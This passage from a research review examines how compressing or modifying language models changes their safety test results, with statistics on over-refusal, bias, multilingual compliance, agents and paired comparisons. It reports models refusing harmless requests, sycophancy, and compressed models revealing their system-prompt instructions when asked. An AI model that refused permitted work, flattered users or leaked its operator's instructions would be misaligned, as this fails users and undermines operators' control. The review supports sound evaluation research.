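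Over-refusal tests can also rank models differently. *SSP-Bench* (2026) found that its own test's ranking agrees fairly well with OR-Bench's (a rank correlation of 0.78) but hardly at all with XSTest's. The paper suggests that XSTest measures a different aspect of over-refusal. Another possibility is that XSTest has become too easy for strong models, which refused so few prompts (one to seven) that their ranking is mostly noise. XSTest is not too easy for some of the small open models that people compress. One with 1.5 billion weights, discussed below, refused half of its safe prompts.

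Studies disagree on whether researchers can skip these tests and infer over-refusal from the refusal rate on harmful prompts. Cui and colleagues found that the two were closely related across 32 models, with a rank correlation of 0.89. But *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* reports almost no correlation (−0.03) between over-refusal and harmful compliance across 21 models. One of those models, Airavata, refused 40.7% of harmless prompts and still gave unsafe replies to 11.7% of harmful ones.

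The two results don't necessarily conflict. The first study counted refusals of harmful prompts, while the second counted unsafe replies, which a model can avoid without refusing by giving a safe answer. The second also used an ordinary correlation, which a few extreme models can dominate. A correlation across different models can't show how pruning changed a particular model. That requires testing both the original and the pruned model on harmless prompts as well as harmful ones.

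### Discrimination and threshold

Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful prompts and 10% of harmless ones. After an intervention, it refuses 95% of the harmful prompts and 20% of the harmless ones. It may now recognize harm better, or it may just refuse more readily.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, separates these two possibilities. As in the earlier invented examples, each prompt gets a score, and the model refuses if the score is above a threshold. Discrimination is how far apart the harmful and harmless prompts' scores are. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, apply the standard formulas to refusal:

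d′ = z(refusal rate on harmful prompts) − z(refusal rate on harmless prompts)

c = −½ × [z(refusal rate on harmful prompts) + z(refusal rate on harmless prompts)]

Here z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(90%) is 1.28 and z(10%) is −1.28. A higher d′ means better discrimination, and a lower c means a lower threshold for refusing.

| | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | d′ | c |
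|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0.00 |
| After | 95% | 20% | 2.49 | −0.40 |

The modified model refuses more harmful requests, but it is no better at telling them apart from harmless ones. Its threshold has dropped.

Real models often change in this way. Gupta and Tanwisuth tested 13 models with eight kinds of system prompt. Every model had a lower threshold when the prompt emphasized refusing than when it emphasized answering, while average d′ varied only from 2.25 to 2.46. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, found a similar pattern when they attached an empty picture to each request. Refusal clearly changed on both harmful and harmless requests in 14 of the 22 model settings, and in all 14 it moved in the same direction on both. A test with only harmful requests would have shown some of these models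 getting safer and others getting less safe, but it would have missed that the first group also refused more harmless requests and the second group fewer.

### What happened when researchers removed layers

*What Breaks and What Comes Back* removed between two and seven layers from each of four small chat models and tested them on 100 unsafe and 100 safe prompts from XSTest. The models refused between 66% and 97% of the unsafe prompts before pruning and between 29% and 51% afterwards.

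Pruning raised the threshold, and the published scores imply that it also shrank the gap between the two refusal rates to between 29% and 64% of its original size. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the gap fell from 46 percentage points to about 17. Some of this may reflect general damage to the pruned models, which had also lost nearly all of their ability to do mathematics. The study's phrase list also counts garbled replies as answers for both kinds of prompt.

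The researchers then repaired the models with short fine-tuning runs, which they call healing. One method divided the training data among skills according to how much each was damaged. Another used trial runs to plan the mixture, and for Qwen it assigned no data to safety. The 68% in the table was calculated from the published balanced score, which averages the share of unsafe prompts refused and the share of safe prompts answered.

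| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | Balanced score | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97% | 51% | 0.73 | 1.86 | −0.95 |
| Pruned, repair based on damage | About 68% | 9% | 0.80 | About 1.8 | About 0.4 |
| Pruned, planned repair | 50% | 6% | 0.72 | 1.55 | 0.78 |

The planned repair retained 99% of the model's safety by the balanced score, even though the share of unsafe prompts that the model didn't refuse rose from 3% to 50%. The score barely changed because the model also stopped refusing most of the safe prompts, and the two changes canceled out. The researchers warn that the balanced score hides this shift.

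The d′ calculation shows that most of the change was in the threshold. Discrimination may have fallen too, but the fall of 0.3 in d′ could easily be chance. With 100 prompts of each kind, the 95% margin on a difference between two values of d′ is about 0.7 here, if the samples are treated as independent. The rise in the threshold is far too large to be chance.

A model can become less safe even if its d′ stays about the same. If it used to refuse nearly every unsafe prompt and now refuses half of them, it is less safe, even if it can still tell unsafe prompts from harmless ones. d′ is useful for diagnosing why the refusal rate changed.

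### What d′ assumes

The formula assumes that the scores of harmful and harmless prompts follow normal curves with the same spread. Two refusal rates aren't enough to test that assumption. If the harmful prompts' scores were only 0.84 times as spread out as the harmless ones', moving the threshold alone would produce exactly the rates in the first and last rows of the table. The apparent loss of discrimination would then come entirely from the formula's assumption of equal spread.

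Youden's J, which was applied earlier to scorers, is a simpler alternative. For refusals, it is the refusal rate on harmful prompts minus the rate on harmless ones. *RefusalBench* (2026) uses it to compare models on biology questions, but replaces plainly harmful prompts with requests that could serve both good and bad purposes. For Qwen, J was 46 points originally, 44 after the planned repair and about 59 after the damage-based repair. The damage-based repair therefore improved discrimination as measured by J, but left it about the same as measured by d′. A paper should always report both refusal rates because the two measures can disagree in this way.

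Perfect scores are also a problem because z(100%) is infinite. Gupta and Tanwisuth use a standard correction that adds 0.5 to the number of refusals and 1 to the number of prompts. With this correction, a model that refuses all 100 prompts gets a z of 2.58, but one that refuses all 500 prompts in a larger set gets 3.09. On an easy set like AdvBench, d′ can therefore depend heavily on the number of prompts.

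d′ also depends on which prompts researchers pair. Blunt requests for bomb instructions are easy to tell apart from questions about soft drinks, so combining AdvBench with XSTest's safe half would inflate most models' scores. XSTest's own unsafe prompts make a harder and fairer comparison. d′ also only describes refusals. A model might detect a harmful request and still answer it, or respond with safe advice, which the formula counts as a failure to refuse.

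All of these calculations depend on the scorer. In the pruning study, the scorer checked the first 300 characters of each reply against a list of 27 phrases. One of the researchers labeled 240 replies without knowing which model had written them. Of the replies the scorer flagged, 94% were refusals, and it flagged 88% of all the refusals in the sample.

The 88% can't apply equally to every model. The list flagged 97% of the original Qwen model's replies to unsafe prompts, which would be practically impossible if it missed 12% of that model's refusals. The list probably misses more than 12% of refusals from some of the other models. If those are the pruned or repaired models, which may phrase their refusals less conventionally, they lost less of their tendency to refuse than the measurements suggest. The measured drops are so large that some loss probably remains.

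### Is over-refusal a safety problem at all?

Someone defending a paper without an over-refusal test could argue that refusing harmless requests makes a model annoying but not dangerous. On this view, over-refusal belongs with the quality scores, and a paper can claim that safety survived without mentioning it.

That's a reasonable way to use the word "safety", and in one case it is enough. If a modified model clearly complies with more harmful requests than its original, it has become less safe, whatever its over-refusal score.

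Papers that claim to preserve safety usually report that the refusal rate on harmful prompts stayed level or rose, but both results are ambiguous. Cui and colleagues found that most of the jailbreak defenses they tested made models refuse more harmless prompts as well as more harmful ones. A system prompt that asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to be safe as well as helpful led it to refuse about 35% more of the harmful prompts and about 55% more of the harmless ones. A general increase in refusals could also explain the puzzling safety gain of Al Hakim and colleagues' protected model. A level refusal rate is ambiguous because a model that has become worse at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones can still refuse as many harmful prompts if it refuses more readily overall. Interpreting the safety result therefore requires measuring over-refusal, whether it is classed under safety or usefulness.

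The remedy also depends on whether a compressed model has only become too permissive or has become worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Gupta and Tanwisuth found that system prompts with more explicit rules, including what to do when unsure, lowered the refusal threshold without clearly changing this discrimination. A better system prompt might therefore restore much of the refusal in a model that has only become too permissive, but in one that has lost discrimination, it would mostly replace harmful answers with refusals of harmless requests.

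## Other harms, languages and settings

Refusal tests cover only the harms that a model can avoid by declining a request. A model can also write a stereotype into a short story or make a biased judgment about a loan applicant while answering a request that no model should refuse. Detecting those harms requires other tests, and results for the same compressed model often differ from test to test.

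### An early audit of eight dimensions

Hong, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding Compressed Trust*, compressed three models with 13 billion weights each, using five methods. They scored each version from 0 to 100 on eight dimensions of trustworthiness and on MMLU, a general knowledge exam. The table shows how some scores changed when compression roughly halved the model's size. A plus sign means improvement.

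| | Llama 2 Chat, 8-bit AWQ | Llama 2 Chat, pruned with Wanda | Vicuna, pruned with Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 0.0 | −17.9 | −19.0 |
| Ethics | −0.8 | −31.8 | +22.3 |
| Fairness | −0.2 | +6.2 | +28.1 |
| Toxicity | +0.2 | −31.7 | +12.4 |
| Privacy | +0.6 | −14.7 | −10.5 |
| Stereotypes | 0.0 | −5.0 | −38.0 |

Pruning reduced the two chat models' general knowledge by about the same amount, but Llama's ethics score fell 32 points while Vicuna's rose 22. Vicuna also improved on fairness but worsened by even more on stereotypes.

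Some of these gains may come from the scoring. Many of the questions expect one of a few set answers, such as "agree" or "disagree", and Hong and colleagues count anything else as a refusal. A refusal counts as safe on the privacy questions, as wrong on one of the robustness tests and as a negative prediction on the fairness questions. A damaged model that no longer gives usable answers can therefore look more private, or look fairer because every group gets the same negative prediction.

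Hong and colleagues concluded that 4-bit quantization preserved trustworthiness, that pruning half the weights did not, and that 3-bit quantization lowered scores on several dimensions of trustworthiness even when the model kept its general knowledge. Later studies mostly agree about average scores at 4 bits, but they have found losses in areas that Hong and colleagues didn't test. When Al Hakim and colleagues quantized Llama-3.1-8B with AWQ, its bias scores on a question-answering test in four languages changed by less than 0.01. Yet the same quantized model gave fewer safe replies to the MultiJail prompts described earlier, with the largest drop in Arabic. Al Hakim and colleagues conclude that quantization "consistently degrades" fairness and safety. This is too strong for fairness, since all five of their quantized Qwen models improved on one of the main stereotype scores. *Decomposed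 Trust* (2025) extends this kind of audit to low-rank compression, which replaces large weight matrices with products of smaller ones.

### Average bias scores and individual replies

In *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026) looked for changes that average scores can hide. They combined 13 bias datasets into PostTrainingBiasBench, quantized ten models in five ways each, and paired every quantized model's reply with the original's reply to the same question. The model picks from fixed options in nine of the datasets and writes text in the other four, where Llama Guard 3 labels the result.

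Only 11.4% of the changes in average bias scores were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and bias was about as likely to fall as to rise. But where the average didn't change significantly, up to 21% of replies still switched between biased and unbiased. Quantization to 8 bits changed about 2% of the average scores significantly, compared with 9% to 13% for the 4-bit methods.

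The switches happened mostly where the original model was unsure. Quantization changed 10% to 20% of its answers when it was nearly undecided between the options, but when it was confident, fewer than 2% changed on most of the datasets. Borderline refusals change for the same reason.

A switch isn't evidence of harm by itself, since a model that was almost equally likely to give either answer may have switched by chance. Switches matter more if they consistently go against some groups. The largest changes in bias that Hua and colleagues report are a rise of 18.6% for men, in the smallest Qwen 2.5 model, and a fall of 14.1% for short people, in a 14-billion-weight one. They describe these changes as occurring "within the same model", but the two figures come from different models. Averaged over all the quantized versions of the larger model, bias rose by 7% for men and fell by 10.3% for short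 people. An average over groups would mostly hide this 17-point gap.

Chance probably exaggerates the extremes, because they are the largest values among many combinations of group, model and method. The scorer, Llama Guard, is another weakness, because a validation check confirmed only 40% to 55% of the changes it detected on two of the datasets with written replies.

### Stereotypes in open-ended text

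Multiple-choice bias tests mainly measure whether a model recognizes a biased answer. *StereoTales* (2026) notes that Claude Opus scores 99.7% on BBQ, a widely used test of this kind, but argues that models that score this well may still produce biased text when they write freely.

In *QuantiBias*, Ferrara (2026) tested whether compression makes this worse. In one of the two main tests, the model has to continue an article that opens with a stereotype. An answer counts as a rebuttal if it challenges the stereotype, corrects it or declines to continue, and as an endorsement if it supports the stereotype. Ferrara also ran refusal tests and BBQ on some of the builds. The table gives changes from each model's full-precision version, in percentage points.

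| Build | Bits per weight | Rebuttals | Endorsements | Standard checks that fell by 3 points or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, Q4 | 5.24 | +1.4 | +1.2 | None |
| Gemma-4-31B, Q3 | 4.01 | +4.4 | −1.5 | Not run |
| Qwen3.6-27B, IQ2 | 2.79 | −24.8 | −0.1 | None |
| Qwen3.6-27B, IQ1_M | 2.27 | −53.7 | +0.3 | BBQ (−20.0) |
| Gemma-4-31B, IQ2 | 2.22 | −27.6 | +16.9 | Refusal of harmful requests (−5.7), refusal of unsafe XSTest prompts (−3.1) |
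| Bonsai-27B | 1.13 | −28.4 | +20.4 | BBQ (−7.7) |

Results changed little down to 4 bits per weight. At 2.8 bits and below, every build rebutted far fewer stereotypes, but not always because it had become more biased. The two lowest-bit Qwen builds repeated the opening of the article in 26% and 53% of their answers. Gemma and Bonsai still continued the article, but endorsed the stereotype more often.

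Bonsai is the clearest example of how little we can learn about other harms from a refusal test. It still refused 98.8% of directly harmful requests, but it declined to continue only 2.9% of the stereotyped articles, compared with 26.1% for the full-precision Qwen model. Bonsai is unusual, though, because its developer started from Qwen and trained it to work at one bit, so the change may come from that training rather than from rounding. The evidence for Gemma is weaker because its rise in endorsements was 16.9 points with one judge model but 5.0 with a second.

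The standard checks flagged three of the four lowest builds, but because of other behaviors. Gemma's refusals fell by about 6 points, which might have prompted a closer look, and its BBQ score stayed perfect. Neither result would have shown that its rebuttals had fallen by 28 points.

BBQ can also detect damage at low precision. According to Ferrara's review, *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (Rath and Maliakkal, 2026) found that 3-bit quantization turned 6% to 21% of previously unbiased BBQ answers into stereotypical ones. That figure leaves out answers that went from stereotypical to unbiased, so the net rise in bias could be smaller.

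The first version of *QuantiBias*, posted in July 2026, made a stronger claim than the current one. Its abstract said that quantized models passed every standard check while producing unprompted stereotypes in about a quarter of their open-ended answers. That share rose only from about 24% to about 27% across the whole range of compression, so most of the bias was already present at full precision. The finding was more about the models' absolute safety than about how well compression preserved it. The current version focuses on changes from full precision and no longer says that every check passes.

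Open-ended tests can give higher safety scores than multiple-choice tests. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave five unmodified models BBQ questions with and without the answer options, and removing the options raised measured safety by 4.8 points. Answering a question in one's own words and continuing a prejudiced article are both open-ended, but they are different tasks, so a paper should specify the task as well as the format.

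### Other languages

A model's safety can change in one language but not in another. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) used a language model to help write 1,000 harmless training examples, then translated them into eight languages. They fine-tuned six small models on each language separately and measured how often the models complied with SORRY-Bench's harmful requests in English and in the language of the training data. Native speakers reviewed the translated requests.

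The table shows harmful-compliance rates for some of the models under the gentler of two training settings.

| Model and training language | English requests | Requests in the training language |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B, Portuguese | 30.2% → 36.8% | 17.7% → 42.5% |
| Gemma-3-1B, Hindi | 30.2% → 44.8% | 16.6% → 43.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Portuguese | 34.5% → 42.1% | 13.2% → 25.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Hindi | 34.5% → 43.0% | 23.0% → 25.3% |
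| Qwen3-0.6B, Hindi | 83.2% → 46.0% | 42.3% → 12.6% |

Testing the Portuguese Gemma model only in English would have shown compliance rising by about 7 points, when it rose by 25 in Portuguese. At the stronger training setting, the larger Gemma-3-4B's compliance in Portuguese quadrupled, while training in other languages generally made it comply less often in English. Testing only in the training language can also miss a rise in compliance. At the stronger setting, the Hindi Llama model's compliance rose to 50.5% in English and fell to 13.7% in Hindi.

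All the original models in the table complied less often in Portuguese or Hindi than in English. That may reflect weaker language skills rather than better safety. If so, training that improves a model's Portuguese could raise compliance by making it better at answering in general. Qwen's large falls in compliance are also hard to interpret, because after fine-tuning it answered fewer harmless requests too.

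These results come from fine-tuning, so they apply more directly to merging than to quantization. For quantization, the best evidence is still the larger loss in Korean and Arabic that Al Hakim and colleagues measured. Translation may also introduce errors. Hawkins and colleagues translated the models' replies back into English before scoring them, and an intervention that garbles a model's Hindi could also affect the translation.

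### Shorter reasoning

Many recent models write long chains of reasoning, which developers try to shorten to save computing time. Some methods train the model to reason more briefly, while others change only its instructions or merge it with another model. *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared several models with shortened reasoning to their originals. In the table, L1 is a training method, "Be concise" is a two-word addition to the system prompt, and TokenSkip removes tokens from the reasoning.

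| Qwen3-8B | Safe replies, HarmBench | Harmful tasks completed, AgentHarm | Admits a question is unanswerable | Multilingual exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.8% | 55.5% | 75.8% | 65.9% |
| L1 | 58.8% | 61.7% | 79.0% | 68.2% |
| "Be concise" | 63.0% | 52.0% | 73.4% | 69.0% |
| TokenSkip | 65.3% | 54.3% | 75.0% | 60.3% |

L1 lowered the model's share of safe replies on 400 prompts by 10 points, a drop too large to attribute to chance, while the two scores on the right improved. TokenSkip's largest drop was on the multilingual exam, but that exam measures general knowledge in 29 languages, so a higher score doesn't mean the model is safer in them.

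Merging produced a similar trade-off. Three merges of a DeepSeek model, made with versions of TIES, scored about 25 points higher than the original on the multilingual exam, but their share of safe replies was 7 to 9.5 points lower. Simple averaging and task arithmetic raised the share of safe replies by 3.7 points but left the exam score unchanged or lowered it.

### Modified models as agents

The AgentHarm column shows how much of each harmful task the model completed as an agent, planning and using software tools over several steps. With "Be concise", Qwen gave fewer safe replies in chat but completed less of the harmful work as an agent. L1 made it look less safe on both tests. But AgentHarm has only 176 tasks, which are variations on 44 behaviors. If each task were a simple pass or fail, the 95% margin on a difference would be about 10 points, so none of the AgentHarm changes is clearly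 real.

Few papers seem to test modified models as agents. Zeng and colleagues report such a test only for Qwen3-8B and its shortened versions, because smaller models often lack the skill to score much above zero. The bias and language studies above tested only what models write, so they would not show, for example, whether a quantized model has stopped asking permission before it deletes files.

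Gringras's main experiment suggests what such a test would have to hold constant. It tested six leading, unmodified models both directly and inside three scaffolds, which are programs that call a model several times to complete one task. Two of the scaffolds changed average measured safety by less than a point. The third split each question among several calls and lowered measured safety by 7.3 points, apparently because most of those calls left out the multiple-choice options.

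Averages hid much larger effects on individual models. On a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, the third scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. If a scaffold's effect depends this much on the model, testing the original model directly but the modified one inside a scaffold could produce a large shift that the modification didn't cause.

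### Instructions that disappear from the cache

Developers put many of a product's rules in its system prompt, and compressing the key-value cache can delete part of that prompt from the model's working memory. *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression* (Chen, Geh and colleagues, 2025) tested five compression methods on a Llama and a Qwen model. Each system prompt contained a rule against revealing the instructions and a directive about how to write replies. The researchers compressed only the system prompt, then asked the model either to do a normal task or to reveal its instructions.

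With the rule placed first, the models kept following the directive well even under heavy compression, but they soon began to reveal the directive when asked. Leakage rose with compression, then fell at the highest levels because the models had lost the text they would have leaked. Someone who tested only the highest level could therefore mistake this loss for the model keeping the directive secret.

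This happened partly because the methods deleted more of one instruction than the other. Suppose the rule is 40 tokens long and the directive is 60, and compression must delete half of the total.

| | Rule (40 tokens) | Directive (60 tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Kept by an even method | 20 (50%) | 30 (50%) |
| Kept by an uneven method | 2 (5%) | 48 (80%) |

Both methods save the same amount of memory, but the second erases almost all of the rule. When Chen, Geh and colleagues put the directive first instead, the models followed it much less well. One of the five methods deleted almost equally from both parts, but it chose the wrong tokens and its models still leaked. Protecting certain keywords from deletion reduced the damage at the same level of compression.

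A plain refusal test can miss this failure because it may not use a system prompt. Chen, Zhou and colleagues found a steady refusal rate after cache compression, but that doesn't show whether a model would keep a rule that exists only in its instructions. The leakage tests measured secrecy and compliance with writing instructions, but not with rules such as "never recommend a dose".

### Why one combined score isn't enough

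Averaging several tests into one score looks like an easy way to cover many harms. *LLMCBench* (2024), an early benchmark for compression methods, does this with two dimensions. Leaving aside its averaging over models and datasets, the formula is

trust score = √(½ × (R² + T²))

where R and T are the compressed model's accuracy on robustness and truthfulness tests, each divided by the original's. If robustness falls by a fifth (R = 0.8) and truthfulness rises by a fifth (T = 1.2), the score is 1.02. The loss shows up as a slight overall improvement, because squaring gives more weight to gains than to losses.

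Zeng and colleagues avoid mixing dimensions, but their efficiency score mixes safety with speed:

E = (new safety score ÷ original safety score)² × √(original reasoning length ÷ new reasoning length)

An E above 1 is meant to indicate a net benefit. Pruning QwQ-32B lowered its share of safe replies to HarmBench prompts from 64.2% to 54.2%, yet the pruned model's E was 1.02. The formula implies that its reasoning was about half as long, which offset the ten-point drop in safe replies.

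Gringras examined whether an average over four benchmarks (bias, truthfulness, over-refusal and sycophancy) measures anything stable about a model. The statistic for this is the generalizability coefficient, G. In its simplest form, it is

G = V_model ÷ (V_model + V_interaction ÷ n)

V_model is the variance from lasting differences in overall safety between models. V_interaction is the variance from models doing better on some benchmarks, and worse on others, than their overall safety would predict. The number of benchmarks is n. If every benchmark showed the same differences between models, V_interaction would be 0 and G would be 1.

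Suppose V_model is 10 and V_interaction is 120. With four benchmarks, G is 10 ÷ (10 + 30) = 0.25, so a quarter of the variance in the models' average scores would reflect lasting differences between them. The rest would depend on which benchmarks the researchers chose. Raising G to 0.8 would take 48 benchmarks.

Gringras estimated the reliability of the average at 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879. Six models and four benchmarks are too few for a precise estimate, so the average could be nearly worthless or quite reliable. Gringras concludes that a decision to deploy a model shouldn't be based on the average alone. The uncertainty is a good reason for that conclusion, but it doesn't prove that such averages are unreliable.

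The coefficient G also describes differences between models, so for retention one would have to recalculate it from the shifts. Hong and colleagues' pruning results suggest the new value could be low, because the same method moved different dimensions in opposite directions. It could also depend on the harms, because Khan and Hadfield-Menell found much better agreement between benchmarks on fraud than on privacy.

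### Choosing held-out harms

A held-out harm should differ from the data used to modify the model. Al Hakim and colleagues used AdvBench and one part of StereoSet, a collection of stereotypes, to decide which weights to protect, then tested fairness partly on another part of StereoSet. The test sentences were new, but both steps compared the probabilities the model assigned to stereotypical and anti-stereotypical text. An improvement on that test might not extend to other kinds of bias. Their test on Jigsaw, where the model classifies real online comments as toxic or not, is more informative because it is less like the data used to choose the weights.

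At least one of the harms tested should be one that refusal doesn't prevent. A third or fourth set of harmful requests mostly tests the same behavior again, and a method designed to protect refusal is likely to do well on all of them. Testing whether a model continues a stereotyped article or keeps to its system prompt measures behavior other than refusal.

The test must also be able to detect a loss of safety. On one dataset in PostTrainingBiasBench, the models gave the safe answer, "can't tell", with very high confidence, and quantization changed fewer than 1% of their replies. A steady score on that dataset is therefore weak evidence that safety survived. A steady score on TruthfulQA or ToxiGen is also weak evidence, because scores on both recovered in edited models that could no longer answer exam questions.

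Researchers should choose the harms and measures before they see any results. Otherwise, they can test ten harms and report only the three that held steady. Even with a single test, they can choose which result to emphasize. In Ferrara's study, the 2.79-bit Qwen build endorsed stereotypes no more often than the original model across all its answers, but endorsements rose by 3.5 points among the answers that continued the article. Ferrara reports both results because either could have been presented as the main finding.

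Researchers can still correct a plan they settled early. Gringras publicly preregistered the main study, then realized that the questions meant to test sycophancy actually tested factual recall. Gringras added a real sycophancy test in a public addendum and kept the original questions as a comparison, so readers can see what changed and why.

A paper only has to test the harms that its claim covers, even though a critic can always name others. The model's intended use can also narrow down which harms to test. A company that compresses the cache behind a customer-service bot has more reason to test for leaked instructions than for biased loan decisions, and a bank has the opposite priority.

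## Repeated runs, paired comparisons and controls

Each safety test produces a score for the original model and a score for the modified model. These scores would usually differ a little even if the intervention had changed nothing important, so a claim that safety survived requires an estimate of how much they could differ by chance.

### How much scores vary by chance

In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) measured this for fine-tuned models. They trained Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on two harmless instruction sets, Dolly and Alpaca, with five random seeds each, and saved a copy after each of five passes through the data. They also trained Llama on its own answers to the same questions, which brought the total to 150 fine-tuned models, counting each saved copy. They tested each one on SORRY-Bench's 440 harmful requests.

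In the most extreme case, Llama after four passes on Dolly, the harmful-compliance rate was 73% with one seed and 82% with another. The models sampled these replies at a temperature of 0.7. Temperature sets how randomly a model picks each token, and at 0 it always picks the most probable one. The nine-point gap therefore combines randomness in training with randomness in the replies.

Five runs that span nine points have a standard deviation of about four points. If two methods were equally safe on average and varied this much between runs, the difference between one run of each would have a standard deviation of about 5.5 points. If a paper trains only one model per method, a five-point advantage could therefore be due to chance.

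Fraser and colleagues also tested the same models five times each, and the scores generally varied more for the fine-tuned models than for the originals. Researchers therefore can't measure the noise in the original model's scores and assume that the modified model's scores are equally noisy.

Rounding has no training seed, but GPTQ and AWQ both depend on a sample of calibration text. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) built 4-bit copies with both methods, using five different calibration samples from the same text collection. In five of eight comparisons, changing the sample changed which method had the higher accuracy. A claim about a method therefore requires testing several builds, because testing one build on more prompts only makes that build's score more precise.

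Sampling can change many individual decisions even when the model stays the same. In *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025), the flip rate of Llama 3.1 8B's decisions on 876 harmful prompts rose from 5.1% at temperature 0 to 23.6% at temperature 1.

Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, tested nine models at 16 bits, with 8-bit GPTQ and with 4-bit AWQ, at six temperatures from 0 to 1, and collected about 2,000 replies for each combination. For seven of the nine models, the 4-bit copy's attack success rate was no higher than the original's. The clearest exception was SmolLM3-3B, the least safe model before quantization, whose rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%.

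Raising the temperature sometimes changed the average rate only modestly but made individual decisions much less stable. At temperature 1, the share of flipped decisions reached 53%. Quantization and temperature mostly didn't reinforce each other. If quantization alone added six points and a higher temperature alone added four, the two together would usually add no more than about ten.

Prasad and Pal conclude that ordinary quantization is usually neutral for safety. Their design can't separate the effect of precision from that of the quantization method, because every 8-bit copy used GPTQ and every 4-bit copy used AWQ.

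### When changed answers cancel out

Average accuracy can hide changes in a model's individual answers. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) compared the answers that original and compressed models gave to the same questions and counted "flips", answers that went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Across six quantization methods and seven tests, accuracy changed by at most 2%, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped.

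Dutta and colleagues found that models are less sure of their wrong answers than their right ones, so quantization changes the wrong ones more easily. When they quantized Llama-2-70B to 4 bits, 5.0% of its right answers on the MMLU exam changed, compared with 13.2% of its wrong ones. Some of the changed wrong answers become right, which offsets part of the loss, while others move to another wrong option. Suppose the original model answered 650 of 1,000 questions correctly. The quantized model would lose about 33 right answers and change about 46 wrong ones. If half of those 46 became right, accuracy would fall by only one point, although 56 answers had switched between right and wrong.

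Changes in safety labels can cancel out even more easily, because a reply that changes label can only switch between refusal and answer. If a model has about as many borderline refusals as borderline answers, and rounding errors are equally likely to flip either kind, the refusal rate will hardly change.

Dutta and colleagues treat flips themselves as damage, because a compressed model is meant to imitate the original. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budathoki and colleagues (2026) object that flips also occur when nothing important has changed. They ran several versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 25,000 questions.

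| Version | Answers that flipped | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, second run | 1.3% | +0.02 |
| Same model, different graphics cards | 2.7% | +0.14 |
| 8-bit weights and activations (FP8) | 8.7% | +0.04 |
| 8-bit key-value cache (FP8) | 9.0% | −0.79 |
| 4-bit weights | 12.6% | −1.73 |

Even the second run changed some answers, because computers round intermediate results and the order of the calculations can vary. The two FP8 versions flipped almost the same share of answers, but only the one with the compressed cache lost accuracy. Judged by the number of flips alone, both would have looked degraded. Kübler and colleagues therefore test whether answers change from correct to incorrect more often than the reverse.

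Their comparison also found a likely software fault. A 4-bit copy of a 70-billion-weight Llama scored 18% in one program, compared with 57% for the original, but lost much less when they spot-checked it in another program. So even when a statistical test shows that a difference is real, the compression method may not have caused it.

### Calculating the shift and its error

In a paired comparison, two models answer the same prompts, and researchers compare the two labels for each prompt. In Kaya's forced-opening test, for example, a judge model labeled the replies of Qwen2.5-3B and its 4-bit copy to 562 harmful requests.

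| | 4-bit copy: harmful | 4-bit copy: not harmful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: harmful | 68 | 33 | 101 |
| Original: not harmful | 68 | 393 | 461 |
| Total | 136 | 426 | 562 |

Let b be the number of prompts that turned harmful (68), c the number that turned safe (33) and n the total (562). The paired shift is the change in the rate, and the label churn is the share of prompts whose label changed in either direction:

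paired shift = (b − c) ÷ n = 35 ÷ 562 = 6.2 points

label churn = (b + c) ÷ n = 101 ÷ 562 = 18.0%

To find the margin of error, give each prompt a score of +1 if it turned harmful, −1 if it turned safe and 0 if its label stayed the same. The average score is the shift. The average squared score is the churn, since both +1 and −1 have a square of 1. The variance of the scores is therefore the churn minus the square of the shift, which gives

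standard error ≈ √((churn − shift²) ÷ n)

with churn and shift written as fractions. Here the standard error is √((0.180 − 0.004) ÷ 562), or 1.8 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 2.8 to 9.7 points. Kaya resampled the prompts by computer instead of using the formula and got 2.8 to 9.8.

If the two rates had come from different prompts, the margin would have been 4.8 points either way instead of 3.5. Using the same prompts narrowed the margin almost as much as doubling the number of prompts would have, with no extra work. Readers lose this benefit if a paper publishes only the two rates, because they can't calculate the churn from them.

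McNemar's test uses the same counts to check whether the shift could be due to chance. It leaves out the 461 prompts whose label stayed the same. If rounding favored neither direction, each of the other 101 labels would be equally likely to change either way, and a split at least as uneven as 68 to 33 would occur less than once in 1,000 tries.

Both calculations assume that the prompts are independent. Rewordings of the same question violate this assumption, because a model that fails one will often fail the others. Kaya tested rewordings of 120 SORRY-Bench questions and therefore resampled whole questions rather than individual rewordings.

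### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "preserved"

Suppose a paper tests 100 harmful prompts and ten labels change, seven to harmful and three to safe. Ten fair coin flips would split at least that unevenly about a third of the time, so the paper could correctly report no significant difference. With ten changed labels, McNemar's test reaches the usual 5% threshold only if at least nine change in the same direction. But the estimated increase in harmful responses is 4 points, with a 90% interval from about −1 to +9, so the data fit a nine-point loss of safety almost as well as no loss.

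A small test can therefore easily find no significant difference even when the model's safety has changed. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) puts the smallest change that a test would detect 80% of the time at about 2.8 standard errors. For 100 prompts with 10% churn, that is nearly nine percentage points.

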